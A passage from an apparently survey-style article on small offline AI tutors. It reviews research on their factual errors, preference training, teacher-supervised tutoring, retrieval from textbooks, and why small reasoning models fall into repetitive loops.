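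This reward does not directly check whether the tutor's statements are true. A false statement lowers the reward only if it misleads the simulated student or makes a judge reject the conversation. The sample replies from TutorRL-7B also contain garbled passages, which may have lowered its score in the comparison. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test their tutors with real students.

The two Qwen models could have scored very low even if most of their statements were true, because one false statement fails a whole reply. If each statement had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a reply with two statements would pass 81% of the time and a reply with ten only 35%. Models without tutoring training probably write longer replies, although Petukhova and colleagues do not report lengths. Under the definition, a tutor could also fail for making up a simpler example with new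 numbers, which is often good teaching.

The judge is another source of doubt, because GPT-5 graded its own replies along with the others and had a reference reply each time. For half of the dialogues, GPT-5 had written either the reference or the stock sentences it came from, so the judge may have marked down replies that took a different approach. The paper gives no figure for how often people agreed with GPT-5's verdicts on factuality. The scores are decent evidence that the unmodified Qwen models make far more errors than GPT-5, but weaker evidence of how often a student would be misled.

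### One mistake from start to finish

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) splits a maths tutor's work into separate tasks, including solving the problem, checking whether the student's solution is right, locating the first wrong step and writing a reply. One problem in the Petukhova study shows what can go wrong in each of these.

A student has to work out how many carrot sticks Matt must eat to get five cookies. Matt's father lets him have one cookie for every two carrot sticks he eats, plus two cookies for cleaning his room. The student divides 5 by 2, gets 2.5 and rounds up to 3.

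A tutor needs the right answer before it can check a student's. Suppose Matt gets two cookies for cleaning and one for every two carrot sticks he eats. To get five cookies, he must eat six carrot sticks. A tutor that left out the cleaning would get ten, and would then tell a student who had correctly answered six to try again. Supplying the tutor with a solution removes this risk, as long as the solution is correct.

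Next, the tutor has to notice that 3 is wrong. This is hard for a small model unless it has the solution, in which case it only has to compare 3 with 6. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scores 70.6 out of 100 on the checking task in MathTutorBench, measured by F1, which combines missed mistakes and false alarms. Half of the solutions in that test are wrong, so a program that called every solution wrong would score 66.7. But comparing final answers misses a student who reaches the right number by a wrong method, such as using 2πr to find the area of a circle of radius 2.

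Locating the mistake is harder still. The supplied solution has two steps, 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and neither appears in the student's work, so the tutor can't just look for the first line that differs. It has to work out that the student left out the two extra cookies and halved the number of cookies, when the rule halves the number of carrot sticks. Qwen3-8B scores 37.1 out of 100 on this task. Llama 3.1 8B scores 29, according to Macina and colleagues, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scores 41.

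In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested how much a supplied solution helps a model locate a student's error, using six models, all much too large to run on a school laptop. On school word problems, GPT-4o found the first wrong step 54.5% of the time without the solution and 63.6% with it. Llama 3 70B improved from 42.5% to 49.5%, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics fell from 45.0% to 30.4%. Whether a model could solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could find the student's mistake in it.

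Much of the difficulty seems to be that the supplied solution often uses a different method from the student's. Srivatsa and colleagues had the models first correct the student's solution, keeping its method and changing only what was wrong, and then compare the two versions. This raised Llama 3 70B to 61.3%, but GPT-4o gained only one more point. The mathematics model often left the original mistake in its rewrite and added false steps later that led to the right answer. Small models might well do the same, but the study did not include any.

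The following three replies contain no serious factual errors, but none is very good tutoring. SocraticLM asked, "How many carrot strips can Matt have?", to which the student would presumably answer 3 again. The best 8B model from the Petukhova study, which had the worked solution, directed the student to the words "half as many", but then wrote out the equation while asking the student to set it up. GPT-5 identified the student's incorrect step, then solved the rest of the problem and gave the answer.

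A supplied solution guards against errors in solving the problem and in most of the checking. It helps only partly with locating the student's mistake, and it can't stop the tutor from miscopying a number into its reply.

### Training small models to make fewer errors

Petukhova and colleagues tried to improve Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in stages, starting by fine-tuning them on about 200,000 tutor turns. Most of these turns came from the dialogues behind SocraticLM, and others came from human teachers tutoring simulated students. With only the dialogue as input, the share of factual replies rose from 11.7% to 43.1% for the 4B model and from 13.7% to 46.3% for the 8B model.

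This was the largest gain of any stage, but for the 8B model more than two thirds of it came from replies to students who were right. In the training data, the tutor answered many correct solutions with a stock sentence of praise and an offer to continue. The finished 8B model replied to one correct solution with "Nicely completed. Would you like more practice?" Such a reply is suitable, but it contains almost no claims that could be wrong. When the student was wrong, only 21.5% of the fine-tuned 8B model's replies were factual.

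The second stage was preference training. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each of 5,878 wrong solutions, and GPT-4.1 then made five worse versions of each reply, changing as little as possible. In one problem, a fuel tank is seven-eighths full, then half full after someone uses 12 gallons. The tank holds 32 gallons, but the student made an algebra mistake and got 64. The good reply asks what equation the student has after adding 12 to both sides. One of the worse versions tells the student that 64 is correct, another only praises the approach, and a third gives away the answer. The other two are vague about the mistake or less clear.

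This produced 29,390 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to reduce the following loss on each pair:

loss = −*w* × ln σ(β × [ln(*p*₊/*q*₊) − ln(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

The model in training gives the good reply a probability of *p*₊ and the worse one *p*₋, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the same probabilities before this stage of training. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Petukhova and colleagues set β to 0.3. They set *w* to 1 for most pairs and to 0.5 for pairs about clarity, because many of the "worse" replies in those pairs were harmless paraphrases. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69 for a pair with full weight. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.51.

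They repeated both stages with extra input: a flag stating whether the student's solution was correct, the worked solution, or both. The table gives the percentage of factual replies.

| Input | 4B, fine-tuned | 4B, then preference-trained | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, then preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 43.1% | 32.9% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| With flag | 56.1% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 39.2% |
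| With worked solution | 48.6% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| With both | 55.7% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 60.1% |

In the fine-tuned models, the flag alone helped more than the full worked solution. This may be because the flag spares the model from checking the answer itself, while a model with only the solution must still compare it with the student's work. A school with an answer key could use ordinary software to produce the flag for most problems.

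After preference training, the extra input helped the 8B model mainly when students were right. Adding the flag and the supplied solution to the dialogue raised the share of factual replies from 54.1% to 76.2% for correct student solutions, but only from 42.2% to 42.6% for wrong ones. The extra information seems to have kept the tutor from finding fault with correct work.

### Where preference training made things worse

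Preference training lowered the factuality of the 4B model given only the dialogue from 43.1% to 32.9%, and that of the 8B model given the flag from 55.6% to 39.2%. Petukhova and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, in the same two stages with both kinds of extra input. Fine-tuning raised its factuality from 38.1% to 84.4%, and preference training then lowered it to 66.7%.

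In all three cases, most of the decline was in replies to correct solutions. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 92.5% to 63.2% on these, but only from 75.6% to 70.6% on replies to wrong solutions. A likely reason is that every preference pair began with a wrong solution, so this stage rewarded finding mistakes but never accepting correct work. For example, when a student had correctly multiplied 23 slices of cheesecake by $4, the preference-trained GPT-4.1-nano asked whether the phrase meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23.

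For the 8B model that had the flag, GPT-5 put 61% of failed replies in the "anything else" category, compared with under 8% for every other model. Something else probably went wrong with that model, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Miscopied numbers

The 8B model with both inputs had the highest share of factual replies among the Qwen versions, at 60.1%, but Petukhova and colleagues noticed that it often miscopied a number from the problem or the student's solution. They made 20,000 more preference pairs by changing the numbers in good replies, then repeated the preference training. The share of factual replies rose to 70.1% overall, and from 42.6% to 57.0% when the student was wrong.

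By the published percentages, the extra pairs reduced the number of replies that invented a detail of the problem or of the student's work from 217 to 133, but replies with incorrect feedback or mathematics fell only from 162 to 144. So the model became better at copying details correctly but only slightly better at judging the student's reasoning. It still made an error in 43% of its replies to wrong solutions, even though it had the worked solution and the information that the student was wrong.

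Petukhova and colleagues call the results with a worked solution an upper bound, because in real use the solution might be missing or wrong. A tutor could write its own solution. Xu and colleagues have Qwen3-8B solve each problem privately before the conversation and keep the draft available throughout, and they find that this especially helps small models stay on track. If the model solves 92.1% of problems, about one draft in thirteen would be wrong, and the tutor would then check the student's work against a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues left out problems beyond the tutor's abilities, so we can't tell from their results how much harm wrong drafts would do.

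They also trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for the progress of simulated students, much as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had done with the older Qwen model. Its score for the teaching quality of its replies rose from 52.5 to 79.2, but its score for locating mistakes fell from 37.1 to 30.3. The versions of TutorRL tested on locating mistakes also did slightly worse than the model they started from. It seems a tutor can learn to ask better questions without getting better at finding the mistake.

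### The comparison with GPT-5

Ten professors and graduate students in language technology compared replies from the final 8B model and GPT-5. They preferred the 8B model's reply in 54.3% of cases. Their most common objection to GPT-5 was that it gave away the final answer.

This result is encouraging for a model that can run on a laptop, but 54.3% is only 19 of the 35 dialogues compared. Raters were instructed to treat giving away the answer as a fault and to tolerate minor inaccuracies, whereas GPT-5 as a judge would have failed replies that contained them. The prompt for the trained models doesn't forbid giving the answer, because they were already trained on preference pairs to withhold it. If GPT-5 worked from the same prompt, adding an instruction not to give the answer might have changed the outcome.

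The raters also preferred the fine-tuned 8B model to the original in 67.6% of cases. They preferred the final version, which added preference training, to the fine-tuned model in 35.3% of cases, and in the rest they preferred the fine-tuned model or called it a tie. The benefit of preference training was therefore much less obvious to the raters than that of fine-tuning.

### When a teacher approves every message

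Errors matter less if someone catches them before the student sees them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this kind of checking on Eedi's online maths platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a large closed model that Google made by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash for teaching. When a student in the tutoring group got a multiple-choice question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. In the LearnLM chats, one of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it.

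After a LearnLM chat, 93.0% of students answered the same question correctly on their second try, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 65.4% after a pre-written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. No student used LearnLM unsupervised, so these results reflect the combined work of LearnLM and its supervisors.

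LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them without any change. An audit after the trial found five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts:

- A draft asked whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. The tutor changed the 2 to 3.
- Another referred to "three numbers" where there were two, and the tutor corrected the count.
- A third gave the student's answer as "Certain", and the tutor changed it to "Impossible".
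- In a question about the chance of snow, a draft gave option C as 0.3. The tutor corrected it to 0.5 and rewrote the question that followed.
- One draft had the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English message, and the tutor deleted it.

Most of these are mistakes about what the student said or what the exercise contained, much like the miscopied numbers in the Qwen replies. None of the five reached a student.

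LearnLM's reported error rate is 200 times lower than the best 8B model's failure rate of 29.9%, but the two were measured too differently for that ratio to be reliable. The LearnLM Team looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so the audit would have missed any false statement in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. Tutors changed about 311 drafts to improve "factual or contextual clarity". A judge as strict as GPT-5 might have failed some of these, and if it had failed them all, LearnLM's rate would be 8.6%.

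LearnLM also had an easier task. Students could ask for a chat at any time, but one also opened automatically after a wrong answer. In those automatic chats, the platform gave LearnLM the correct answer with an explanation. Eedi's question writers link each wrong option to a common misconception, so the platform also supplied the misconception behind the student's choice. LearnLM mainly had to write a short message with one question in it, while the 8B model had to find the mistake in a free-form solution by itself. A fair comparison would give both models the same exercises and information, and have the same judge read every reply.

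A small model might do much better with a diagnosis like Eedi's, though neither study tested this. A bank of diagnosed questions would be easy to store on a laptop, but it wouldn't help when a student typed a question that wasn't in it.

Human approval is harder to provide for a small offline tutor, because a student using one at home without an internet connection has nobody to check or edit its replies. The trial needed qualified teachers on call during lessons. They caught errors, but 44.3% of their edits changed the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on after getting the answer, and 19.5% changed the tone.

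## Giving a small tutor the course material

A textbook covers far more questions than a bank of prepared exercises and takes up little space on a laptop. Developers usually connect a textbook to a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the book for passages related to the student's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take its facts from the course material rather than from its parameters.

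### From textbook to answer

Suppose a student asks an offline biology tutor where in the cell glycolysis happens. Glycolysis is the first stage in breaking down glucose for energy, and it happens in the cytoplasm, the material between the nucleus and the cell's outer membrane. The later stages happen mostly in the mitochondria, so "in the mitochondria" is a plausible wrong answer.

Before anyone uses the tutor, its developers cut the course material into passages. For the Rice University tutor, Hevia and colleagues cut three free biology textbooks into blocks of 300 tokens. Cutting by length can split an explanation. If one block ends with "Glycolysis splits glucose in two" and the next begins with "This happens in the cytoplasm", neither block alone answers the question of where glycolysis happens. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline phone assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar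 that cuts its documents at headings instead and labels each passage with the headings above it. Its 87 medical guidelines became 63,650 passages, taking up about 275 MB.

The best passage length may depend on the subject. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (2026), which describes a tutor for the learning platform Moodle, reports the best results with passages of 512 characters in science and technology and 1,000 in the humanities.

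An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The one in MAM-AI produces 768 numbers per passage. When the student asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **p**:

similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| × |**p**|)

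A result of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In a toy example with two numbers per vector, suppose the question is (0.8, 0.6). A passage on glycolysis at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and a passage on mitochondria at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.94. Both passages are about how cells get energy, and the score reflects that shared subject matter rather than whether a passage contains the answer, so the search can easily return the wrong one.

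The software takes the nearest few passages, two in the Rice tutor and three in MAM-AI, and puts them in the prompt with the question. Taking more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also gives the model more irrelevant text. In the Moodle tutor, increasing the number of passages from ten to fifteen retrieved no more of the needed material and only added distracting text.

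Follow-up questions make the search harder because a question like "Why there?" doesn't name its topic. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, found this problem in CourseChat, a tutor for six business courses that runs Llama 3.1 8B on a university's own computers. They added software that works out the topic from the recent conversation. With the same model, CourseChat then kept the right topic in 346 of 360 test follow-ups, up from 127.

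The model then writes its reply, which can be wrong even when the prompt contains the right passage. It may ignore the passage and write "mitochondria" from its parameters, or it may pick the wrong word out of the text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was asked who directed *Schindler's List* and answered "Liam Neeson", an actor in the film whose name it took from the passage.

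Finally, the book may not cover the question. A school textbook probably won't explain how glycolysis differs in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. Unless the developers set a minimum similarity, the search returns the nearest passages anyway, and related text can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Li and Iwata (2026), in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, asked a local 7B model 25 questions whose answers were not in its store of course syllabuses. The model generally declined fewer of these questions when it was given more passages.

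### When the textbook lowered the score

Hevia and colleagues tested the Rice tutor on high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, each with four options. They scored its answers against an answer key, without a judge.

| Model | Without the textbooks | With two passages |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 41.0% | 33.0% |

The two smallest models scored about 25%, the same as random guessing, so their results can't show whether retrieval helps. The 1.7B model scored above chance on the biology questions without the textbook passages, but adding them lowered its score by eight points.

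To check whether the passages were simply unhelpful, Hevia and colleagues put the text of the correct option into the prompt. The 1.7B model then chose correctly 50.4% of the time. When they added two textbook passages to the same prompt, its accuracy fell to 29.5%, lower than its score with no help. They also replaced the textbooks with a store of the test questions and their correct answers. The model scored 58.8% when given the nearest entry, which should have been the question itself, and 30.8% when given the two nearest entries.

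So adding one entry that answered a different question undid most of the benefit of having the right answer in the prompt. But SmolLM2 1.7B seems unusually bad at sticking to the text it is given. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public services, scored models on how closely their answers followed a supplied text. Models of up to 20 billion parameters averaged 0.61 out of 1. SmolLM2 1.7B had the lowest score, 0.20, while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.81 and matched the best large models. The Rice result is therefore a better reason to avoid building a tutor on SmolLM2 than to give up on retrieval.

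### How well newer and larger models use a passage

Pandey's study covers more sizes, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and separates what retrieval adds from what it destroys. Each model first answered general-knowledge questions without any passages. Pandey then supplied a passage that contained the answer. Qwen2.5 7B now answered 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong before, but lost 41.6% of those it had got right. It had originally known 18.5% of the answers, so the net change in its score was

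0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = +4.2 points

With passages from an ordinary search, the gain on unknown questions was only 8.0% and the loss on known ones was 51.2%, for a net change of about −3 points. Based on these figures, a 7B model benefits from a textbook only if the search is close to perfect.

The scoring probably makes this look worse than it is. An answer had to match the expected words exactly, so a full sentence naming Canberra as the capital of Australia counted as wrong. Pandey estimates that accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The same rule may explain some of the "lost" answers, because a model tends to give longer answers when it is given a passage first.

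Another problem is that Pandey accepted any passage that contained the words of the answer. The store held about 2% of English Wikipedia but had an acceptable passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, so many of the supplied passages probably mention the answer only by chance. One model replied that it could not tell from its passage who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counts this reply as a failure, but the passage may not have identified the composer.

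*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) used passages that matched the questions, and small models did much better. A model judge gave Qwen3-8B the highest correctness score of six models, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The small models' main weakness was refusing to answer far more often.

Retrieval can still make current models' answers worse. Ren tested Gemma 4 E4B on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, with gpt-oss-120b as judge. Gemma's answers covered about 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. In an earlier round, a better embedding model raised the share of retrieved passages that were useful from 27% to 40%, but the answers did not improve. The test was in medicine rather than tutoring, but a school might well install the same model on a laptop today.

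Larger models can also lose accuracy when given retrieved material. In *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, adding a fixed set of retrieved abstracts lowered accuracy by 18 and 21 points for two recent Qwen models and by 31 for gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen models treated the abstracts as complete. When the search missed the relevant one, they treated the information as unavailable, and one model's abstention rate rose from 23% to 75% of questions. gpt-oss-20b mostly stopped without answering.

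A failed search can also produce a new falsehood. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave six models passages from programming textbooks and asked them 90 popular questions. One question was about "yourself", a rarely mentioned operator in the language Smalltalk. The search did not find it, and the smaller models answered that no such operator exists. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by using information from their training.

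In that study, only 22% to 40% of the statements in a typical answer closely matched anything in the textbook, even though the prompt asked for page references throughout. Sovrano and Bacchelli suggest that models add background and examples that the search never looked for. Also retrieving passages for related questions, such as what a dependency is when a student asks about "dependency injection", raised the figure for Llama 3 8B from 33% to 55%. Extra text helped this model, unlike SmolLM2. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that a 4B model cited its sources more faithfully as it saw more of each one.

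*PustakAI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) also found that course material helped. It tested models on 739 exercise questions from Indian textbooks for English and science in grades 6 to 8. Giving the models the relevant chapter raised scores for all three small models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer, so copying the chapter's wording tends to raise them. The experiment also didn't test whether a search would find the right chapter, because the models were given it directly. But some of the questions were about the plots of stories in the textbook, which a model has little chance of answering without the text.

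### Can a small model match GPT-4o?

Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala (2025) make the strongest claim for retrieval in a small tutor. In *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance*, they conclude that small models with good prompts and retrieval can match large ones. They built assistants on eight open models for a graduate course in linear algebra and statistics, with 726 lecture slides and other readings to retrieve from, and compared them with GPT-4o, OpenAI's large closed model from 2024.

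The test had 21 theory questions and 29 assignment questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers graded the answers themselves. The table gives the average number of acceptable answers for each type of question, and the last column adds the two averages.

| Model | Theory (of 21) | Assignments (of 29) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 20.6 | 27.1 | about 47.7 |
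| Granite 3.3 8B | 14.1 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 22.9 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 18.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0 | 27.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 16.1 | 10.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.6 | 3.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 20.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.0 | 8.2 | 23.2 |

Three open models matched GPT-4o on theory, and Gemma 3 slightly beat it on assignments. But none came close to it on both, and a student needs one tutor for the whole course. The best total among them was seven questions below GPT-4o's. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, and Sharma and colleagues class it as a large model.

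To pass an assignment, an answer had to guide the student without giving the solution. In an earlier trial of that instruction, DeepSeek-R1 followed it in one run out of six and Llama 4 Scout in none. These two models probably failed most assignments because they gave the solution, so the low scores don't necessarily mean bad mathematics.

Katharakis and colleagues also report that retrieval cut the average hallucination rate from 37.19% to 0%. They don't define a hallucination or give rates for each model. The 0% rate is also hard to reconcile with Gemma 3's performance, since it gave acceptable answers to fewer than half of the theory questions even with the slides. Some of its unacceptable answers may have been incomplete rather than false, but Katharakis and colleagues don't separate the two. They also don't give scores on the 50 questions without retrieval, so readers can't tell how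 much the slides helped.

A small audit of CourseChat makes a rate of zero look even less likely. Out of ten replies, the course material fully supported three and partly supported one. In four cases the search missed material in the store, and two replies contradicted their source. Every citation led to a real passage, so a real page reference can accompany a false statement. These figures are not an error rate, because an AI agent reviewed the replies and Shapiro and Lindemann chose the requests to diagnose problems.

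The assistants in the GPT-4o comparison would not have worked offline, because an OpenAI service computed the vectors. A school could replace that service with a local embedding model like the one in MAM-AI, but would then have to test the search again.

### Giving the model less to do

Walusimbi and colleagues avoid most of these problems in Arapai, the Ugandan mathematics tutor, by giving its 2-billion-parameter Gemma model much less to do. Arapai stores objectives, solved problems and exercises by topic, so the software can look up material for the student's current topic without vector search. Walusimbi and colleagues expected a model this small to approve wrong algebra, so they use fixed rules to mark the student's answers. The rules mark multiple-choice, numerical and one-step algebra answers without error, since the developers can list every correct answer in advance.

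The model writes only explanations and feedback. Its prompt names the topic, the difficulty level and the type of mistake, such as confusing the sign of the discriminant with the number of roots of a quadratic equation. On an ordinary laptop, the model writes a short explanation in about three seconds.

But the sample prompt in the paper contains no course text, so the explanation of the discriminant still comes from the model's parameters and can be false. Walusimbi and colleagues expect the narrow prompt to keep the explanation correct, but they did not test this. Their evidence is informal comments from roughly 90 people at demonstrations, and the prototype covers only quadratic equations, one of about 14 units in the syllabus. Six subtopics at three levels would need eighteen core explanations, which a teacher could write and check, leaving the model to rephrase them.

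*Noēsis* (2026) supports this kind of design. Its software works out the answer to a factual question beforehand and puts it in the prompt word for word. A 2B model then no longer trails on factual accuracy. CourseChat does something similar for practice, with 435 stored questions, hints and answers that instructors have not yet reviewed.

### Which errors retrieval can remove

Retrieval is most useful for facts that a model has had little chance to learn. Without the syllabuses, the 7B model that Li and Iwata used declined to answer 70 of 75 questions about a university's courses, and general training would not have taught it the answers. Retrieval is useful for the same reason with a story in a school reader or a date that appears in few books. It can make answers worse on standard topics such as glycolysis, where the model may already answer correctly and an irrelevant passage can lead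 it to a wrong answer. A school could test for this by asking the model the same questions with and without the textbook.

A passage can also correct a wrong formula, such as 2πr for the area of a circle, but the model can still misapply the right one. Business students face a similar problem when the model drops the conditions a passage sets on a claim. In a separate trial for CourseChat, a larger Qwen model received a passage on the possible benefits of holding cash and described them as guaranteed.

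Textbooks don't record what a particular student was thinking, so a tutor can't use retrieval to find out why the student went wrong. In tests by Petukhova and colleagues, even a worked solution, which is more specific than a textbook page, helped only partly.

A model that has read a fact correctly may still contradict it later in the conversation. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), several models given data about places reproduced every figure, then abandoned the data when a user confidently asserted something false. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters kept to the data more often than Gemma 3 12B did.

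## Why small models get stuck repeating text, and how it is stopped

Course material gives a tutor better facts, but it does not stop the tutor from repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine open reasoning models fall into loops. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers counted a response as a loop if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. A looser test, which looked for any ten-token sequence that appeared ten times, mostly added harmless cases, such as a long expression that the model needed at several steps of its algebra.

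The models worked on problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths contest for high-school students, and made 20 attempts at each problem. These are some of the results with greedy decoding:

| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
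| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and OpenThinker3 looped far more than the teacher model whose text it was trained on. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what the small model learned. The 1.5B OpenThinker3 also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

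A school tutor would probably loop much less often than this, because contest problems and greedy decoding both encourage loops. The type of model also matters. Phi-4, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, hardly looped on the same problems, while its reasoning version looped in 43% of its responses. But two other instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, did loop.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found a similar split on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating sentences on 2.9% of the tasks and digits on 17.9%. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B repeated sentences on 10.4% and digits on 18.9%. A tutor without a reasoning mode is therefore unlikely to loop in an explanation, but it might loop when a student asks for a square root to many decimal places.

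Recent small models still have trouble stopping. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model that received a garbled string of characters with no question. The model wrote that it should ask for clarification, then analysed the string for another 19,498 tokens, until it reached the length limit. A Qwen3.5 model composed a short request for clarification, labelled it as the final answer, and then kept announcing the final answer.

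### Why the easy repeat wins

One of the contest problems pairs twelve letters into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The 1.5B OpenThinker3 counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took the text from just before the loop and had the model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful new idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the small model's.

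Their explanation is that restating a fact is easy to learn and finding the next step is hard. They prove a simple version of this. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, and each calls for a different correct move. In the training text, the writer makes the correct move with probability 1 − *p* and an easy move, which is the same in every situation, with probability *p*. A model that cannot tell the situations apart fits this text best by matching the overall frequencies:

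P(easy move) = *p*

P(each correct move) = (1 − *p*)/*n*

If *p* is 0.3 and there are five situations, each correct move gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding then always picks the easy move, which has 0.3, even though the writer preferred the correct one by more than two to one. With two situations, each correct move would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would pick it, but with three it would get only 0.23.

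When a student is stuck on the area of a circle, a tutoring model can restate the formula whatever the student's mistake is. A useful hint depends on the mistake, such as confusing area with circumference or reading r² as r times 2. If the model cannot tell five such mistakes apart, restating the formula is its most probable response. If the student is still stuck, that response is again the most probable, so the model repeats it.

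Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on walks through a toy maze with one junction, where one of five paths led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start the other 30%. With greedy decoding, the trained network mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, compared with 20% expected from choosing a path at random. On a maze with shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

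Loops can also arise when no move is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after each dead end. A perfect copy would give each path a probability of 0.2, and the trained network was off by about 0.05. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, whereas errors that changed at random between visits would usually have put a different path first each time. Greedy decoding therefore kept sending the network down the same dead ends, and it reached the goal in 44% of trials, compared with about 99% when it chose with some randomness.

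A tutor with several equally good ways to explain πr² could get stuck like this because it is slightly more likely to choose one of them. OpenThinker3 did something similar on a problem about divisibility by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake several more times.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

Repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, showed this with Pythia, an older family of research models with no training in conversation. They gave a model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue by greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the continuation repeated itself, and the probability of the repeated text rose with each cycle. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment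 in which this probability rose almost steadily with the number of repeats and then levelled off at a high level.

When the software picks tokens at random, how long a loop lasts depends heavily on the probability of another round. If that probability stays at 0.5, the loop has about a 0.1% chance of lasting ten more rounds. At 0.95 the chance is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%.

A very small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to cause this. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every thousand maze walks with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained network began each trial much as before, but once it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1. Without the added walks, that probability stayed roughly constant.

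A reasoning model often starts repeating ideas before it repeats any wording. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by their internal representations and found that the model returned to the same few groups while its wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent at this stage. Software that checks only for identical text therefore detects the problem late, when a student may already have read several versions of the same thought.

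### Repetition from one reply to the next

A model that never loops within a reply can still send the same explanation twice. Suppose a tutor has three ways to explain the area of a circle and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the student's response made no difference to the choice, the probability that two replies in a row use the same explanation would be

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

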